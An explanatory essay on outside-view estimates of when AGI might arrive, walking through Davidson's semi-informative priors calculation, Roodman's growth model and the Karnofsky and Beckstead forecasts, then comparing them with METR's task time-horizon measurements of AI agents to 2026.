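# Outside-view estimates of AGI from 2020–2022, compared with later progress and forecasts

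## What did the outside-view estimates of 2020–2022 say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, a computer system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. It has been a central aim of AI research since the field took shape at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956, but people still disagree about when, or whether, it will be built. Between 2020 and 2022, several researchers made numerical estimates of when it might arrive. Some deliberately ignored what AI programs could do and based their estimates on how often comparably important technologies appear, how long people had already been trying to build AGI, and how the world economy has grown since farming began.

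Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (March 2021) gave the best-known figure, about an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), an American grant-maker that wanted such forecasts to guide its spending on the risks of advanced AI.

### Outside and inside views

Suppose a couple want to know how long their kitchen renovation will take. Their builder adds up the time for each step, from stripping out the old units to tiling and painting, and estimates about five weeks. This is an inside view, a forecast from the particulars of the case. Their neighbour instead asks how long it took to renovate six other kitchens on the street, and learns that the typical job took nine weeks. This is an outside view, a forecast from the record of similar cases. The six kitchens are the reference class, and the share of them that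 overran is a base rate.

An outside-view estimate depends on which past cases are counted. A neighbour who uses past building projects on the road to predict how a new one will go must decide whether to include the loft conversion at the end of the road, or the project a family abandoned halfway when they ran out of money. The record of past projects doesn't determine which ones to include, and the estimate changes with the choice.

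The couple can use nine weeks as a prior, meaning their estimate before they look at the details. They then learn that the pipes are new and the builder has no other work, so they lower the estimate, perhaps to seven weeks. A forecast that takes into account everything the forecaster knows is called an all-things-considered forecast.

David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) cites the finding of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that adding outside views to inside ones improves accuracy. Roodman, an economist who was at Open Philanthropy, thinks the friction between the two is often what helps. He does not conclude that the outside view should override the inside one.

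In Davidson's strict version of the exercise, someone goes into isolation in 1956 and receives one message a year, giving the number of AI researchers, the amount of computing power they used, and whether AGI exists yet. The answer to the last is always no. Davidson estimates what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI by some later year. He deliberately leaves out achievements such as a chess program beating a world champion or a language model writing an essay, and describes his result as a prior, which other evidence can then change. So the 8% was not his estimate based on everything known about AI in 2021, though it is easy to mistake it for one when it is quoted without this context.

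### AGI and transformative AI

Davidson defines AGI as a program, or a collection of programs, that equals or beats any human at virtually any cognitive task and costs no more than paying the human to do it. "Any human" includes the best specialist in each field, and a system that matched a specialist at a hundred times her salary would not qualify. A set of narrower systems would qualify if together they could perform virtually any cognitive task at that standard and cost.

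Other forecasters used a different threshold, transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, also gave a more detailed definition that could be met in any of three ways. AI systems could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then transforms the world. They could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or over half of all wages in 2016. Or a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition.

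Davidson's test concerns what programs can do, while Karnofsky's basic definition concerns what happens to the world, and this difference affects every comparison that follows. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enough to count as transformative and still be useless at most jobs. Karnofsky intended "transformative AI" to be the looser term, and thought that anything meeting the usual definitions of AGI would probably be transformative too. If he is right, transformative AI should be at least about as likely as AGI by any given date, so an 8% chance of AGI and a 10% chance of transformative AI don't really conflict.

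### The figures side by side

Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (2021) gave his overall forecast for transformative AI, which he now defined as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". In September 2022, the philosopher Nick Beckstead published probability forecasts on behalf of the Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

| Author | Date | Event | Method | By 2036, or nearest date | By 2100 |
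|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | March 2021 | AGI | Rule for learning from repeated failure, with inputs from common sense and historical analogies | About 8% (plausible range 1–18%) | 20% (range 5–35%) |
| Laplace's rule, in Davidson | March 2021 | AGI | The simplest such rule, with no information about the technology | 20% | About 55%, by continuing the same arithmetic |
| Roodman | June 2020 | Explosion of world output | Statistical model of economic growth since 10,000 BCE | No probability; median year 2047 | Near certain, if the model holds |
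| Karnofsky | 2021 | Transformative AI | Judgement across several kinds of evidence | More than 10% | About two-thirds |
| Beckstead, Future Fund | September 2022 | AGI, judged by its effect on the world | Judgement across several kinds of evidence | 20% by January 2043 | 60% by January 2100 |

Davidson's two figures and Roodman's curve are outside views. Karnofsky and Beckstead gave all-things-considered forecasts, in which outside views were one ingredient.

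Even Davidson's 8% is not purely an outside-view estimate, because part of it depends on estimates of how much computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, or evolution performed in producing brains, and on projections of how fast AI research would grow. Replying to readers of Open Philanthropy's forum post about the report, he also conceded that knowing AGI had not arrived may have influenced the starting odds he found plausible, and said that, if so, those odds were too low.

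The Laplace figure of 20% is more than double the same report's headline estimate of 8%. Pierre-Simon Laplace devised his rule for cases where only the past successes and failures are known. Counting each year from 1956 as one attempt at AGI makes 64 failures by the end of 2020. The rule then gives a 65/81 chance that the next 16 attempts also fail, which leaves a 20% chance of success by 2036. Davidson rejected this as too high because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and over 90% within the first decade. He replaced those odds with lower ones in a longer calculation and arrived at 8%.

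### Roodman's growth curve

Karnofsky drew on Roodman's work on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, though that work contains no forecast of AGI. The series starts at $1.6 billion (in 1990 dollars) in 10,000 BCE, with four million people living at subsistence, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. Over that span, the growth rate of output rose. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took millennia.

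The simplest equation for this makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is output and s is a constant. If B is zero, the growth rate is the same at every size, which is ordinary exponential growth. If B is greater than zero, a larger economy grows faster in percentage terms. One reason to expect this is that a bigger and richer population has more ideas, and one person's use of an idea does not stop anyone else from using it. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55. At that value, leaving aside shocks and depreciation, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take just over three times as long as the first, so output becomes infinite on a definite date.

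In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and announced, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that population growth peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

Roodman contributed a model in which random shocks, such as a plague or a thousand-year delay in inventing the wheel, speed history up or hold it back. Starting from 2019, the fitted model gives a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes, though he had hoped to find that explosion was possible but not inevitable. The median explosion year is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. That range reflects how precisely the data determine the median, assuming the equation has the right form. Using other selections of the data moved the median to 2041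 or 2060, while shifting the most doubtful ancient figures up or down moved it to 2043 or 2050.

Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data before each point and checking where the next observation fell in the predicted range. The observations for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, so the model underpredicts the industrial revolution. The four observations since 1990 were all low in the range. Because the model has overpredicted the size of the economy for three decades, the date it gives is probably too early, though the slowdown could also be temporary.

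Roodman did not believe in infinite output either, which would break the laws of physics. He took the result to mean that if the long-run pattern continues, some sort of economic explosion will follow, most plausibly through AI. When he added natural resources to a related model, it produced a collapse instead. To derive a date for AGI from this work, one has to assume that the explosion happens, that AI causes it, that this AI is general, and that it arrives somewhat before the explosion. Roodman did not take those steps, and the research institute Epoch AI left him out of the tables in its January 2023 review of AI forecasts because he had made no explicit forecast.

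Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, from June 2021, includes a more modest argument, which it calls an ignorance perspective, that doesn't rely on the curve. The argument is that growth has accelerated greatly over history and we may not trust any detailed explanation of why, so it would be rash to rule out another acceleration.

### The forecasts that mixed their evidence

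Karnofsky's 2021 forecast was a more than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The evidence he weighed included a survey of AI researchers, which implied a roughly 20% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2036. It also included Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast based on the computing power that brains and evolution used, which he summarised as a more than 10% chance by 2036.

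Karnofsky put Davidson's and Roodman's results in a separate part of his summary, on the burden of proof. He used them to answer a sceptic who thinks transformative AI this century is so outlandish that only overwhelming evidence could make it credible. He concluded from Davidson's work that the history of AI is short, that investment in it is rising fast, and that nobody should therefore be too surprised if it succeeds soon. An 8% prior is high enough to support that argument, but it was never the main basis for his own estimates.

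Karnofsky's figures also show that the pure outside view and the mixed forecasts differed mainly over the decades after 2036. Their probabilities for 2036 were close, at 8% and "more than 10%" respectively. For 2060, Karnofsky quotes Davidson's central estimate as 13%, while his own figure is about 50%.

The Future Fund offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved Beckstead's 20% estimate for 2043 down to 10% or up to 45%, and $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%. (FTX filed for bankruptcy soon afterwards, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very likely go unpaid.) He imagines a world in which, for any job a human can do, some program can do it for $25 an hour or less, and he counts AI as AGI once it powers a transformation as profound as that world would see. Although he calls this AGI, it is closer to Karnofsky's transformative AI than to Davidson's AGI.

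He said that the probabilities were his own, not necessarily those of the fund, and that he meant them as fair betting odds. Davidson's 8% was one of his starting points. He also expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving for decades, and was very uncertain about how much computation AGI would need. Progress in deep learning (the training of large neural networks, which drives most current AI) impressed him enough that he would not rule out AGI within five to ten years, but not enough to move his estimate far from those of his other models. He described his probability as spread across the years to 2100 in a rough trapezoid, about twice as high at the start as at the end. That shape implies a roughly 14% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

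These estimates agree, but they are not independent. Karnofsky drew on the work of Davidson and Roodman. Beckstead drew on the work of Davidson and Cotra, and recommended Karnofsky's. Davidson, Roodman, Cotra and Karnofsky were colleagues. Beckstead acknowledged citing Open Philanthropy heavily, partly because he knew its work. Karnofsky agreed with critics that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular.

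### High and low outside views

Among the explicit models compared in Epoch AI's review, those built on base rates gave later dates for AGI than those built on the details of AI development. This gives some support to the common assumption that an outside view of AGI must be sceptical. Besides Davidson's model, the review covered one based on the number of research insights AGI might need and an extrapolated rate of discovery, which gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2050 and 15% by 2100. Another, based on how many times the economy doubled between past shifts to a new mode of production, gave 8% by 2050 and 21% by 2100.

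But the pattern depends on which outside views are included, and that comparison leaves out both plain Laplace and Roodman. Laplace's rule gives 20% by 2036, the same as the survey of AI researchers that Karnofsky cites and twice his own lower bound. Roodman's median of 2047 for an economic explosion is earlier than the 2052 that Epoch AI gives as the median for Bio Anchors, an inside view. Estimates within Davidson's report range from 1% to 28%. The top figure comes from measuring effort in computing power, starting the count late and assuming at the outset that AGI was fairly easy. These outside-view estimates were all made without considering what AI could do, yet they differ widely because the method depends so much on the choice of reference class and starting odds. This doesn't make the higher figures better, since Laplace's 20% follows from a claim about 1956 that hardly anyone would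 accept.

### Why 2036?

Davidson chose 2036 so that readers could compare his result with Karnofsky's May 2016 statement that transformative AI had a probability of at least 10% within the next 20 years. Davidson's footnote gives the probability as more than 10%, but Karnofsky wrote "at least", and Open Philanthropy kept that wording when it later restated the forecast. Karnofsky was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support the 10% figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

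The two estimates are less comparable than their shared date suggests. Karnofsky was forecasting transformative AI, and his evidence was largely an inside view. He found surveys and trends of little help and put more weight on long conversations with three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about recent progress and the remaining technical problems. His forecast covered the 20 years from 2016, while Davidson's 8% covers the 16 years after 2020 and assumes that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. Davidson told forum readers that his estimate for 2036 would drop to about 4% if 2028 ended without AGI.

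The end of 2036 is still ten years away, so nobody can score any of these forecasts yet. But we can compare them with what people expect now, and test parts of them by checking whether research effort and computing power grew as Davidson assumed and how much of his definition existing systems already meet. Even after that date, the outcome alone will be weak evidence about whether 8% was a good estimate, because events with that probability happen about one time in twelve.

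## How was the figure of 8% by 2036 calculated?

Davidson started from Laplace's rule, which gives 20% by 2036. Replacing the parts he thought unreasonable lowered this to about 4%. He then counted researchers and computing power as well as years, which raised it to about 8%.

### Laplace's rule

Laplace's own example was the sunrise, as judged by someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the N days so far. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising on any given day, and that before the first day every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises in a row, the probability of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). Simply dividing sunrises by days would make tomorrow's sunrise certain, even after only three days. Laplace's formula in effect adds two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without,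 and takes the share of all the days that had a sunrise.

With AGI, the record consists of failures. Add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the 64 failed years up to 2020, and there is one success in 66 trials, so the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/66. If 2021 fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The probability that all 16 years to the end of 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

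because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That leaves the 20% for AGI.

The same arithmetic produces the implausible odds for 1956. With no failures on the record, there is one imaginary success in two imaginary trials, hence the 50% for the first year. The chance within ten years is 1 − (1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11), or 91%. The ten-year figure also depends on how long a trial lasts, which ought to make no difference. Two-year trials give an 83% chance of AGI in the first decade, and one-month trials give 99%. (The figure for 2036 stays near 20% either way, because by then the failures outweigh the starting odds.)

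Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived yet. Davidson points out that people in 1956 already had another reason for doubt, because ambitious research projects usually take a long time. Anyone who accepts this must lower the odds for the first year, which also lowers the odds of AGI by 2036.

### The four inputs

He kept Laplace's picture of repeated trials with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and made four of its features adjustable:

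- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial, before anyone has seen a failure. Laplace's value is 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes is the number of imaginary successes added to the record. The fewer there are, the faster the estimate falls as real failures accumulate. Laplace's value is 1.
- The regime start-time is the date from which failures count.
- The trial definition fixes what counts as one attempt. So far it has been a calendar year.

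Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior when common sense and historical comparisons set these inputs. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, there are v virtual successes and n trials have failed, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

E(p) = 1/(N + n/v)

Here p is the unknown chance of success per trial, and E(p) is the best estimate of it. The formula starts from an imaginary record with v successes and a success rate of 1/N, which must contain v × N trials. Adding n real failures makes the success rate v/(vN + n), and dividing the top and bottom by v gives the formula. With Laplace's values, N = 2 and v = 1, the result is 1/66, as before.

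Davidson's central values are N = 300 and v = 1. After 64 failures, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures in a row is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 16/379, or about 4.2%.

A first-trial probability of 1/300 is easier to judge as a waiting time. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of AGI reaches 50% after N − 1 trials. Someone who held this view in 1956 would therefore have given AGI a 25% chance within the first century of research and a 50% chance by about 2255.

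The 64 years of failure to develop AGI lower the estimate surprisingly little. Starting from 1956, the same inputs give a 5.1% chance of success over 16 years, and the failures since then reduce this only to 4.2%. Davidson explains why with a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If she initially put the chance of rain on any day at 1/2, her estimate falls to 1/12. If she started at 1/50, it falls only to 1/60, because ten dry days are about what she expected. Likewise, someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from its absence after six decades.

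He concludes from this that, in his framework, the failure to build AGI so far can't by itself justify a probability much below 5% by 2036. This contradicts the common argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried to build it for so long without success. To justify a lower probability, a forecaster must either have thought before research began that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, or use evidence that the framework leaves out.

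### Virtual successes and the starting date

Two of the inputs matter little when the first-trial probability is low. One is the number of virtual successes, which Davidson chose by asking how far an estimate should fall after repeated failures. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years of research then fail. With 0.1 virtual successes, the estimate drops to 1/600, which he thinks is far too much, since 50 failures are no great surprise at those odds. With 10 virtual successes, it drops only to 1/105, and to 1/110 after 100 failures, which he thinks is too little. With one virtual success, it drops to 1/150 after 50 failures, which seemed to him the most reasonable result, followed by the 1/200 that comes from half a virtual success. In the central case, using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

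The starting date is more disputable, because 1956 is only when the field got its name and programme. Counting from 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, gives 4.1%. Counting from 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a brain may use, gives 4.8%. One could also argue that people have tried to automate their work since society began, and count from 5000 BC. That lowers the result to 0.22%, but only because the calculation treats every year since then as an equal attempt at AGI.

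Davidson corrected for this by weighting each year by world population, world economic growth or the growth of French income per head (he used France because it has long records and was near the technological frontier). On these measures, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as between 139 and 220 modern years. This gives a probability of about 3% by 2036, so even this extreme choice of date lowers the central estimate by only about a percentage point.

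### Choosing the first-trial probability

The first-trial probability, by contrast, can plausibly vary by a factor of ten or more, and the estimate varies with it. Davidson looked to four reference classes for guidance.

He gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that an established scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 successes of this kind, with a median completion time of 75 years. He argues that it would therefore be rash to give AI research almost no chance of reaching one of its central aims within a century. His lower bound is a 3% chance within 100 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/3000. His conservative estimate, which tries to allow for the failed projects missing from the list, is a 25% chance within 100 years, or 1/300. His optimistic estimate is a 50% chance within 50 years, or 1/50.

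Another class consists of the other transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020. It serves as a check on the method, which would predict an implausible number of revolutions if it gave each of them the same generous odds as AGI. Davidson supposes that there are ten such technologies and that, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them will arrive in a decade. This puts the first-trial probability below 1/100, and a stricter expectation of 0.25 puts it below 1/300. He thinks the class is highly relevant in principle, but has very little faith in the numbers.

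He also considered how often technology has transformed work and society. He assumed that this has happened twice and that it is more likely in years of faster technological progress. AGI can't be more likely than a transformation of any kind, so this gave him an upper limit of 1/130. The weakness of this approach is that history has very few examples on the scale of AGI, and possibly none.

Of the four reference classes, mathematical conjectures have the best data. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence for AI forecasting, studied how long notable conjectures stay open and found that an unsolved one has about a 1/170 chance of being settled in the next year of research. Davidson considers this class the least informative because proving a theorem is probably not much like building AGI.

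So the most relevant class has only a loose connection to any number, and the class with good data has doubtful relevance. Davidson says as much. He calls all the arguments "fairly weak", thinks that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction, and used no formula to combine them. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and on "~1/300, perhaps higher" if he had to pick a single value. The other technologies of 2020 and the history of transformations supply only upper limits, so what keeps the number from being tiny is the record of established fields, along with the mathematical conjectures that he trusted least. His choice of 1/300 is exactly his conservative estimate for the established fields. (His reviewers suggested quite different comparisons, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality.)

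With a calendar year as the trial, one virtual success and a start in 1956, the choice has these consequences:

| First-trial probability | AGI within the first 100 years of research | AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/200 | 33% | 5.7% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/500 | 17% | 2.8% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% |

At the bottom of the table, where the first-trial probability is lowest, halving it nearly halves the estimated probability of AGI by 2036. The effect is weaker at the top, because the years of failure reduce a high initial probability proportionally more than a low one.

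Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a clear illustrated guide to the method, misstates Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. His best guess is 1/300, or a third of one per cent, and 4% is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would mean even odds of AGI by about 1980. The guide also counts 65 failed years, to 2021, while Davidson counts 64, but this makes almost no difference to the result.

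### Counting researchers instead of years

A calendar year is a crude unit of effort, because the handful of people who worked on AI in 1960 count as much as the many thousands who worked on it in 2019. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far.

He treated percentage increases, rather than single researcher-years, as trials because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI would take. If each researcher-year counted as one trial, exponential growth in the field would concentrate most of the probability around a particular decade, and someone that uncertain could not justify such a narrow estimate.

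He also had a theoretical reason, from a model of research by the economist Charles Jones:

rate of progress = δ × L × A^φ

In this equation, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ determines whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. During the twentieth century, the number of researchers rose exponentially while technology improved at a fairly steady percentage rate, which implies that φ is less than 1. The level of technology is then proportional to total researcher-years raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). If φ is 0.5, for example, the power is 2, and 1% more researcher-years raises the level of technology by 2.01%. Davidson adds the assumption that every 1% improvement in AI technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so every 1% increase in researcher-years also has a constant chance of producing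 it.

This trial needs its own first-trial probability, which he derived from the old one. The calendar-year figure of 1/300 was meant for a typical research field, so he set the new value to reproduce the calendar-year results for a field growing at a typical rate. He took that rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research effort between 1930 and 2014. A field that grows faster completes more trials in a year.

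AI research had grown faster. None of his sources reported how fast the number of AI researchers had grown. Some gave a head count for a single year, while others tracked papers or conference attendance, and they suggested growth rates from 3% to 21% a year. He preferred the AI Index, Stanford University's annual compilation of AI data. It showed that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades, and he used 11%.

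A field growing at 11% has about two and a half times as many 1% increases each year as one growing at 4.3%. The 64 years of failure therefore count as about 160 typical years, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. Putting these into the earlier calculation gives roughly 40/(300 + 160 + 40), or 8%. The probability rises by less than a factor of two and a half because the faster growth also increases the number of past failures. If the typical field grows at 8.6%, the top of the range he found for individual fields, AI's growth is less unusual and the estimate falls to 5.1%.

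### Counting computing power

The third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to train an AI system. This training compute is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The definition assumes that AI advances through larger training runs, a hypothesis Davidson found interesting enough to explore but did not endorse.

The number of trials depends on how much computing power costs and how much developers spend on it. He starts the count with one dollar's worth at 1956 prices. By 2020 the price of a given amount of computation had fallen by 11 powers of ten, and training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had taken around 3 × 10^23 FLOP at a cost of some $4.6 million. The largest training run had thus grown by nearly 18 powers of ten in all. By 2036 he expected the price to fall by another two powers of ten. For spending on the largest run in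 2036 he used a conservative figure of $100 million and an aggressive one of $100 billion. (The heading of his table for the aggressive case reads "$100 million", but his text and later tables show that he means $100 billion.)

He then tried several ways of estimating the first-trial probability. One was to ask how many doublings of compute are worth one doubling of total researcher-years. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is equivalent to about five and a half doublings of compute, and total researcher-years had roughly doubled in the same period, so he used a ratio of five. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then 7% with conservative spending and 13% with aggressive spending. If one doubling of compute is worth one doubling of researcher-years, the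 two figures are 13% and 22%.

His other ways of getting a number come from biology:

- The lifetime anchor gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in its first 30 years. His colleague Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP per second, which makes about 10^24 FLOP in all. The result is 8.9% or 16%, depending on spending.
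- The evolutionary anchor gives AGI a 50% chance by the time a run uses as much computation as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, which Cotra put at 10^41 FLOP. It also assumes that AGI was impossible below 10^21 FLOP, about what a brain performs in two weeks, on the grounds that developers would need to run a system at least that long to find its faults. The result is 13% or 22%.
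- A third model spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 powers of ten between 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP, and reserves the rest for larger amounts. Each power of ten gets 4%, and the result is 15% or 29%.

The evolutionary anchor gives higher probabilities than the lifetime anchor, even though it assumes that AGI probably needs 10^17 times as much computation, because it starts counting failed attempts later. On the lifetime anchor, AGI had nearly even odds of arriving by 2020, so the fact that it didn't greatly lowers the estimated chance of early success. The evolutionary anchor only counts attempts from 10^21 FLOP upwards. GPT-3 exceeded that threshold by a factor of about 300, so there are hardly any failures to lower the estimate.

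Davidson averaged the results of all four calculations and both spending forecasts to reach a central estimate of 15% for compute trials. He admitted that the biological figures didn't fit the spirit of his exercise, and that even the ImageNet figure wasn't strictly allowed. He kept them because they gave answers broadly similar to those from his other methods.

### From three estimates to one

Counting trials in calendar years gives about 4%, in researcher-years 8% and in compute 15%. To combine these estimates, Davidson put a starting weight of 30% on each kind of trial and the remaining 10% on the possibility that AGI can't be built. He chose these weights by intuition.

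The initial weights then have to be updated, however. Davidson illustrates this with a button rigged by a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if it landed tails, a 1% chance. If you pressed the button and heard nothing, you would conclude that the coin probably landed tails and that the next press is less likely to make a pop than you first thought. Similarly, because AGI didn't arrive by 2020, an estimate on which it was likely by then loses weight, and the hypothesis that AGI is impossible gains some.

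Davidson lists the exact inputs for the final mixture. It assumes spending of $1 billion on the largest training run by 2036, divides the 30% for compute between three of his four calculations, and leaves out the model that spreads probability evenly. Working through these inputs gives approximately the following:

| Part of the mixture | Starting weight | Weight after no AGI by 2020 | Its own chance of AGI by 2036 | Percentage points contributed |
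|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 33% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 26% | 8% | 2.1 |
| Compute, by comparison with research | 5% | 4% | 9% | 0.4 |
| Compute, lifetime anchor | 10% | 7% | 11% | 0.7 |
| Compute, evolutionary anchor | 15% | 18% | 16% | 2.9 |
| AGI impossible | 10% | 13% | 0% | 0 |

The contributions add up to about 7.5 percentage points. Davidson gives 7.5% in his final table and 7.3% in a footnote, and reports the result as 8%. He doesn't think digits beyond the first significant figure mean much.

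The evolutionary anchor contributes the most to the 8% figure, although its initial weight was only 15%. Together, the two biological anchors contribute almost half of the total. If their weight had gone to the other compute calculation, the estimate would have been about 6%.

### Which inputs matter most

Davidson's summary of how the answer changes with its inputs covers each kind of trial separately. "Low" and "high" here combine a first-trial probability of 1/1000 or 1/100 with cautious or bold forecasts of research and spending:

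| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-year | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The first-trial probability matters most and has the weakest support. The choice of trial matters second most, moving the central estimate from 4% to 15% with the same starting odds. When trials are measured in researcher-years or compute, the estimate also depends on forecasts of how fast research and spending will grow, which can be checked against later data. The starting date makes a big difference only when the first-trial probability is high, because a late start then excludes failures that would have lowered the estimate substantially.

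The number of virtual successes has little effect on the final mixture. Using half a virtual success throughout lowers its probability from 7.3% to 6.6%. Allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible also has a modest effect. In the calendar-year case, giving that possibility a starting weight of 20% lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%.

It does, however, give Davidson a further argument against a high first-trial probability. Suppose someone in 1956 thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was impossible, and a 1/10 chance that it would arrive in the first year if it was possible. By 2020 they would have to be 67% sure that it was impossible, just because it hadn't arrived. Davidson finds this implausible and considers it a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

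He got the ends of his 1–18% range by choosing several inputs that all lower the estimate or all raise it. The 1% figure uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, no compute trials and a 20% weight on AGI being impossible. The 18% figure uses a first-trial probability of 1/100, spending of $100 billion and mostly late starting dates. He regards both as fairly extreme.

### What the method leaves out

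None of these inputs describes what an AI system can do. Davidson excluded all evidence about the achievements and methods of AI research, including comparisons with human abilities, estimates of how far the field had progressed toward AGI, and extrapolations of its progress. He also excluded the opinions of AI researchers, analogies between AI systems and the structure of the brain, and arguments from physics or the theory of computation. His list of exclusions also includes estimates of the computation AGI would need, even though his calculation uses the biological anchors.

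The rule excludes even the argument that AGI wouldn't arrive before 2023 because the best systems of 2021 were nowhere near it. He acknowledges that this makes the early part of his forecast too high. Epoch AI read his published curve as giving about 6% before 2030 and 11% before 2050, so more than half of the probability for 2020 to 2050 falls before 2030. Anyone who was sure in 2021 that AGI was at least five years away could have counted those years as failures in advance, which lowers the figure for 2036.

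A related objection is that no technology has the same chance of success every year. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because too many of the necessary steps were missing. Davidson tested this by supposing that AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. The yearly chance of success is then close to zero at first, rises for some decades, and slowly declines. He kept the chance of AGI within the first century at 25%, as in the central case, and recalculated the 4.2% figure for calendar years. It rose to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, because keeping the century's total fixed moves the probability removed from the early years into later ones.

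But that result assumes the forecaster doesn't know how many achievements were still missing in 2020, so only one might remain. Davidson also calculated the chance of AGI by 2036 for a forecaster who does know, giving each achievement Laplace's generous odds of 1/2 in the first year. With one still missing after 64 years of trying, the chance is again 20%. With two it is 4%, and with three it is 0.8%, if progress on each is independent of progress on the others. He didn't use these figures because they require a judgement about the state of AI in 2020. He also excluded surveys of AI researchers, which gave higher probabilities for the coming decades than his method did, but he advised readers who trusted those surveys to raise their estimates.

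## How close has AI come since 2023 to what the estimates meant by AGI?

Davidson's definition of AGI combines three tests: breadth (virtually any cognitive task), level (as well as any human) and cost (no more than the human would cost). A pocket calculator passes on level and cost for long division but fails on breadth. The definition doesn't cover physical work, so a robot's failure to load a dishwasher is evidence against AGI in this sense only if the robot's planning is at fault.

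In his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson gave four examples of tasks at which AI was not close to human performance: being a good parent, running a company, writing a novel and conducting scientific research. He thought AI was progressing fast, but not fast enough to reach that level within the next few years. The best-known measurements since then mostly cover programming and puzzles, where a computer can check the answers. Scientific research is probably the easiest of his four examples to test, because it produces papers that experts can grade.

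### Longer tasks

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, expresses progress as a time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has over a hundred tasks. It pays professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent, a model that works step by step with tools such as a code editor, attempt each task six times. Agents usually manage the short tasks and fail the long ones, so METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

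GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, roughly 200 times as long. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, with a horizon of 16 hours or more, and warned at the same time that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The chart has no values for several other recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

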